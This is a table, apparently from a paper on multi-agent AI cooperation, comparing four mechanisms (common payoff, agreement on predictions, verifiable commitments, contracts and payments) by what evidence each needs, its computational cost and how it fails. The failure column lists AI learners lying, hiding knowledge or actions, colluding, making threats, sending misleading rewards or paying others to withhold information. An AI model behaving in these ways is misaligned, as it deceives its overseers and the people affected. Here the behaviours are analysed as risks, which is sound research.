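| Common payoff | Evidence that every learner really has the same reward | A full search grows exponentially with the number of learners; a local search for a symmetric optimum is often practical | A maker can give its learner a different reward |
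| Agreement on predictions | The other parties' predictions, and the outcomes afterwards | Polynomial, with the number of rounds proportional to the number of parties | A learner can hide what it knows, lie or influence the outcome |
| Verifiable commitments | The other program's code, or a proof that it has a stated property | Finding a proof can take exponentially long; checking one is usually quick | Learners can commit to threats or collusion, or cause harm that the stated property doesn't cover |
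| Contracts and payments | Evidence of the actions that trigger a payment | Little if the contract makes good behaviour best whatever the others do; otherwise the learners still have to solve a game | Learners can hide their actions, send misleading rewards, demand payment for restraint or pay others to withhold information |
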